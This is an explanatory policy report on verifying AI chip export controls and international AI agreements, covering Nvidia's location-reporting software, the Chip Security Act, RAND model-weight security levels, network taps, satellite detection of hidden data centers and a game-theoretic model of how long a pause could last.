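On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, about as many as Shavit assigned to one company in his worked example. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and no list of covered models. The signed reports work only on the two newest generations of chips.

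A more basic weakness is that smugglers will not install the program. Their chips would show up only as missing, and only if somebody kept a registry of every chip that should report, as Shavit had proposed in 2023.

Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. He explained, in part, that Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia's sales records therefore do not show where a chip ends up.

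Senators asked specifically about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Huang said that Nvidia's staff had inspected Megaspeed's data centers and got the impression that the company did not want them to look at some of the boxes. He also testified that he had believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Whether or not it had, the first warning came from an in-person inspection, which fits what Baker had found in the nuclear record. With reliable location reports from every chip, Nvidia would have depended less on its staff's impressions.

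### The Chip Security Act and the rule on renting

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported AI chips. By 4 December 2026 it was close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Its two companion measures are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Beijing had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

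The Chip Security Act would require less engineering than its name suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would count periodic audits at the buyer's site as a "chip security mechanism" and let the Commerce Department choose between audits, signal-based location checks and other options. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a cheater could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Shavit had randomised the snapshots in his design for the same reason. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and could then require only techniques that are feasible at the time.

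That last condition gives chipmakers' views on feasibility a lot of weight. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had agreed in technical discussions that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, Fleet Intelligence already runs on 100,000 GPUs, which makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general.

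Location checks cannot stop a Chinese company from using chips in Singapore over the internet. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott citing reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Commerce Department had addressed the problem in November with a rule on renting. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an overseas data center now needs an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the scale that export rules normally use, so the limit would be roughly 760 H100-equivalents. Enforcing it depends on knowing who the customers are, which requires checking paperwork more than checking chips.

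### Objections to controls built into chips

Nvidia objects most strongly to remote shut-off. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in kill switch or back door is a weakness that hackers and hostile states would eventually exploit. This is a good argument against licences that expire, because whoever stole the regulator's signing key, or blocked renewals, could threaten every chip that needed a licence. The argument is much weaker against location checks, because signing a random number gives nobody control over the chip. The H100 already has the parts to sign one. Nvidia makes the same distinction, and says that Fleet Intelligence contains no kill switch.

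The industry also fears losing sales, because foreign buyers may avoid chips that report their location to the US government. China's internet regulator gave some support to this fear in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Three companies that make location technology replied in a letter to Congress that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They acknowledged that they would profit from the bill, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet summarising an NBC report. Neither side has offered much evidence. Nvidia already tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so the sales most at risk are in third countries, where buyers might accept a location check in exchange for quicker access.

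Surveillance is a more serious worry for some designs than for others. A simple location check reveals only a distance. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how hard each GPU is working, its memory traffic and its power draw, which could reveal something about a customer's business. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it gathers, but that does not limit what an auditor may later ask for. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes adding a processor in a sealed enclosure that would confirm a single fact, such as that a model had passed a safety test, and reveal nothing else. This design is still only a proposal, and the institute suggests a three-year public research programme of about $30 million to build a prototype.

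Remote shut-off gives whoever issues the licences a power they could use even against an ally during a trade dispute, and engineers can do less about this problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them. Ansari finds that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and expects many states to reject any system that concentrates the power in one place. Until someone works out the details, the case for location checks is considerably stronger than the case for shut-offs.

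### Protecting model weights

Controls on chips matter less if a rival can steal a finished model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), describes 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a developer's weights, sorted into nine groups. The routes involve staff, buildings and suppliers as well as software, so no single safeguard covers them all. The report also sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

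| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
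| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps are large, and the last is a hundredfold increase in budget. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and encrypting them even while the chips are using them. This encryption relies on the same protected areas that location checks use. They warned that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

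In 2025, leading developers adopted the general approach but not its highest security levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard called ASL-3. The standard was meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed specifically at the company. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the two standards are not equivalent despite the matching number. One ASL-3 measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At an illustrative cap of 10 megabytes per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than two days, which gives defenders time to notice.

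Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's security levels directly, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required stronger security for highly capable models but didn't name a RAND level. None of the three companies promised SL5.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concluded, largely from interviews, that a determined state could steal from or sabotage American AI data centers. Anthropic's own exclusions also suggest this.

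Baker gave three reasons for information security, and developers have acted most fully on the protection of model weights. They now publish standards for it, although the 2025 standards largely failed to address the most dangerous attackers. There has been much less progress on the cryptography that Baker hoped would make inspection tolerable. According to Ansari, hardware that could prove facts about a training run without revealing the model still needs research. For now, American auditors will rely on location data and site visits.

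Baker's remaining reason was to protect chip companies' secrets and so keep the supply chain in a few allied countries. Governments share that aim but have pursued it mainly through export law. The Dutch company ASML already cannot sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and the MATCH Act would limit the sale and servicing of other equipment and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. Negotiators have softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

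## Checking agreements between rival states, 2025 and 2026

If two rival governments agreed to limit AI, each would have to convince the other that it was complying, and neither could simply send its own regulators into the other's country. Baker returned to this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025), which sets out how one state could check another and which of the necessary tools were still missing. Baker wrote most of the report, and his co-authors include Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims.

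The report covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, including training the most advanced models and running them for large numbers of users. It leaves out smaller projects, partly because checking them would be more intrusive. The rules could concern models, data or code. For instance, a treaty might require developers to test whether a model helps people build weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. The report draws on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations.

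### What the verifier has to establish

Owners of large data centers would first declare, confidentially, which chips they had and what they had used them for. The verifier would then need to establish four things:

1. The owners used their declared compute as they claimed.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. The known data centers did no other large-scale work.
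4. Nobody has a large hidden data center, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

A careful cheater will choose the kind of violation least likely to be caught. If a system would catch 95% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of the fourth, its detection rate against such a cheater is close to 20%.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four tasks by itself, so the others would serve as backups.

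| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and models they run | The prover controls the chips and may have made them |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables log a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Full coverage requires redesigned network hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise, and a prover might fake the records |
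| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels, possibly for a reward | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees on agreed topics | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third countries cannot easily check the findings |

On-chip features would reveal the most about what a chip did, but they are the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

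Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing data centers. A verifier using power meters would check whether declared work seemed to take too long, used more power than it needed, or did not fit the pattern of power use. These measurements have a margin of error, so some undeclared work could go undetected. Precise coverage might also require one device per chip, or millions of devices in total.

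The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would normally involve many people who could reveal it. Employees could also expose attempts to tamper with chips or sensors. This protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research.

The layers share some weaknesses, although Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". A small team of loyal employees could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and taps and sensors can't monitor a site where nobody has installed them. The report's technical measures against hidden sites are tracking chips from the factory onwards, or building chips and servers that block forbidden work.

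Baker and colleagues found a plausible response to every method of evasion they identified, but they concluded that a determined state could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers made substantial progress on a set of open problems. Researchers still have to work out how to confirm from network data that a cluster did only the declared work, how to detect faked training records, and how to predict how much power a given job should use. Someone also has to build the taps, the sensors, and secure clusters that both sides can guard. Most of these problems received little or no attention in early 2025. The report cited $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices, and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more generally.

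### Safeguards against the verifier

In 2022 a commenter asked who would use Baker's tools and how responsibly, and this report gives a fuller answer. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Limiting it to very large projects would exclude most computer users. To guard against spying through taps and sensors, both sides would use the same simple, open designs, take apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limit how much data each device could send.

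Devices that can shut chips down need stronger safeguards. Petrie and colleagues had suggested requiring approval by several parties. The report also proposes letting the prover issue its own operating licences while the verifier monitors the chips that issue them. The verifier would then learn about every licence but could not refuse one. This solves much of the problem of remote shut-off, but it means the verifier cannot stop a violation directly.

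Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but the report also declines to recommend research on them because governments could abuse them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) does include lie detection among 28 possible mechanisms, along with sting operations and software that monitors researchers' work devices. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use such measures for political repression. Technical limits on a device do little to prevent this abuse, because the danger is what a government does with the people it monitors.

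### How a network tap could work

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, turned the idea of a network tap into a detailed design. They place it where a data center connects to the outside world, so that it sees everything entering and leaving. It works as follows:

1. All traffic passes through a gateway, which copies the contents for checking.
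2. The gateway removes places where the prover could hide a message. It overwrites spare fields in each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover supplies the data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hashes, repeats the computation and reports only the result.

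As in Shavit's design, the hashes commit the prover to its records, and random sampling limits how many need checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data center handles.

The prover must be sure that the verifier's processor is not sending out secrets along with the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the prover an identical copy of the outgoing signal, so the prover can compute the hashes itself and compare. To generate the random numbers used in step 2, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the outcome. The design's main advance over relying on security features in the AI chips is that it needs no chip that both sides trust.

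The largest remaining leak is through the answers that AI models produce. Repeating a computation may not reproduce the original result exactly, because the arithmetic varies slightly, and a prover could hide information within the permitted differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the arithmetic exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026.

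The gateway does not directly detect secret work whose results stay inside the building. It also depends on guards and inspectors to ensure the data center has no other connection. Within Baker's division of the task, it helps check what declared data centers did, but it cannot find undeclared ones.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft on which Baker gave feedback, describes a complete system built around such taps. It notes that a hash mismatch may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. Treating every mismatch as a violation will destroy the agreement through false alarms, but the checks won't deter cheating if the prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction. The draft proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but leaves the details of the procedure open.

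### Prototypes and test beds

The most advanced demonstration concerns the second of Baker's four tasks, testing a model's properties. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations can inspect test code together and then run it on one another's private data without revealing the data. In the Lawfare article *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) judges that companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because the underlying chip features were not designed to withstand attacks by a great power.

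Work on the other tasks is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Other groups, however, have built traffic-cleaning equipment that runs at that higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

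Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to equip two servers at a government-funded research institute, each with eight H100s, with a system that would check where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute's team would try to break the system, using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the parties would publish the failures as well as the successes. Baker and colleagues had called for this kind of hostile testing. Lucid gives itself 18 months and says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack".

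One of its targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That is a useful start on sixteen chips, but in a data center with 100,000 chips the same error could hide the work of 10,000.

### Finding hidden data centers

In 2022 Baker suggested satellite images as one way to find secret data centers. By 2025 he and his co-authors had moved them to a list of supplementary methods, which they considered too limited or too easy to evade to form a layer of their own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how much such methods can achieve.

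They found that satellites can mostly detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these sites need cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A one-megawatt site is much harder to detect because its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A power company's records would show a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads, and a rival state may refuse to share the records.

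The threshold rests on one analysis, in which a program classified satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. The cooling equipment is a separate reason to expect detection rates to drop somewhere near that size. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not treat 10,000 H100-equivalents as a lower limit on what anyone could find.

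Investigators could also use sales and company records to trace chips. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, although it had looked just for large facilities.

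These estimates assume that no state is trying to hide its sites. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the largest of these to be difficult to conceal. Baker's idea therefore works best for finding large sites that are undeclared but not deliberately hidden, and is much less reliable against the determined violators he had in mind. Tracking new chips from the factory would help more in the long run, because inspectors would then have to search only for chips sold before tracking began.

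### When less compute is enough

Rules tied to the size of a training run work only while dangerous models need large runs. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability, and better chips fit more computation into a smaller building. Satellites would probably miss a site with a thousand chips, which in the earlier example needed about four months to perform 10^25 operations. If a treaty lowers its limit to keep up with better algorithms, it will cover even smaller sites.

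Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given AI capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while societies prepare defences against them. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or research that uses a lot of computing power, but this would have considerable drawbacks.

Scher considers limits on research itself, which would slow improvements in algorithms. He cites an analysis of the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of the innovations behind them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Large experiments are easier to detect, and many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so limits on big clusters would still slow researchers.

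Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people currently have the skills to advance the frontier of AI, few enough for whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies to focus on. If AI systems learn to do the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any experts, which is why Scher regards secret data centers as the most difficult challenge.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries could sustain a pause while their computing power keeps growing. The leading country starts six months ahead. If it stops and the other secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as the gap narrows and there is less to copy. Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months after two.

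Let w be the number of months available to catch a cheater, and m the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose one. The chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a successful pause, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

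Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the pause, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. One unit of m costs 27 on the same scale, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. In the model, w falls below that after 18.9 months, so the agreement can no longer sustain itself.

If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the limit becomes 25.5 months. If the cost of monitoring is halved instead, the limit is 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. Gan examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause, which is far longer than any of these limits.

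The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he places on survival and control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though in the main example the original leader still reaches the final level of AI first after it restarts. The exact months therefore deserve little weight. The model's more convincing point is that a monitoring system that is fast enough at the start of a pause may be too slow later, unless the agreement also slows the growth of compute.

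### Whether tools or politics come first

MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" for such pacing.

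Supporters of this view hold that verification tools make agreements possible. Harack argues that the United States and China could verify a treaty without giving up their secrets, which would remove one of the main reasons to refuse one. There is some evidence that mistrust is an obstacle. In a May 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause as well. Reliable verification would let the United States check whether China had paused.

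A state can have the tools to verify an agreement and still refuse to let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assess only technical feasibility, warn that legal and commercial barriers and concerns about sovereignty may stop an agreement before technical limits do. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong exchange about the 2026 draft system, a commenter objected that the system fails if a government can build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. The response was that the solutions are "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped". Politics also shaped the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, where the parties reached a treaty by leaving out what they could not agree to verify.

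Each view fits a different part of Baker's task. Technology is a serious bottleneck for declared data centers, because even two willing governments would today lack tested equipment to confirm what the chips had done. For hidden data centers, access to sites, chip sales records and people willing to talk helps more than better instruments, and governments control most of that access. Some checks, such as on-site inspections, need political consent far more than new technology. Ansari rates these inspections as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously.

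Export controls offer a chance to work on both problems before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using them to test methods that could later support international agreements, including video tours of data centers in which an auditor directs the camera. These tests would be easier than checking an agreement between rival states, because a company that wants American chips has a reason to accept an audit, while a rival government that makes its own chips may not.
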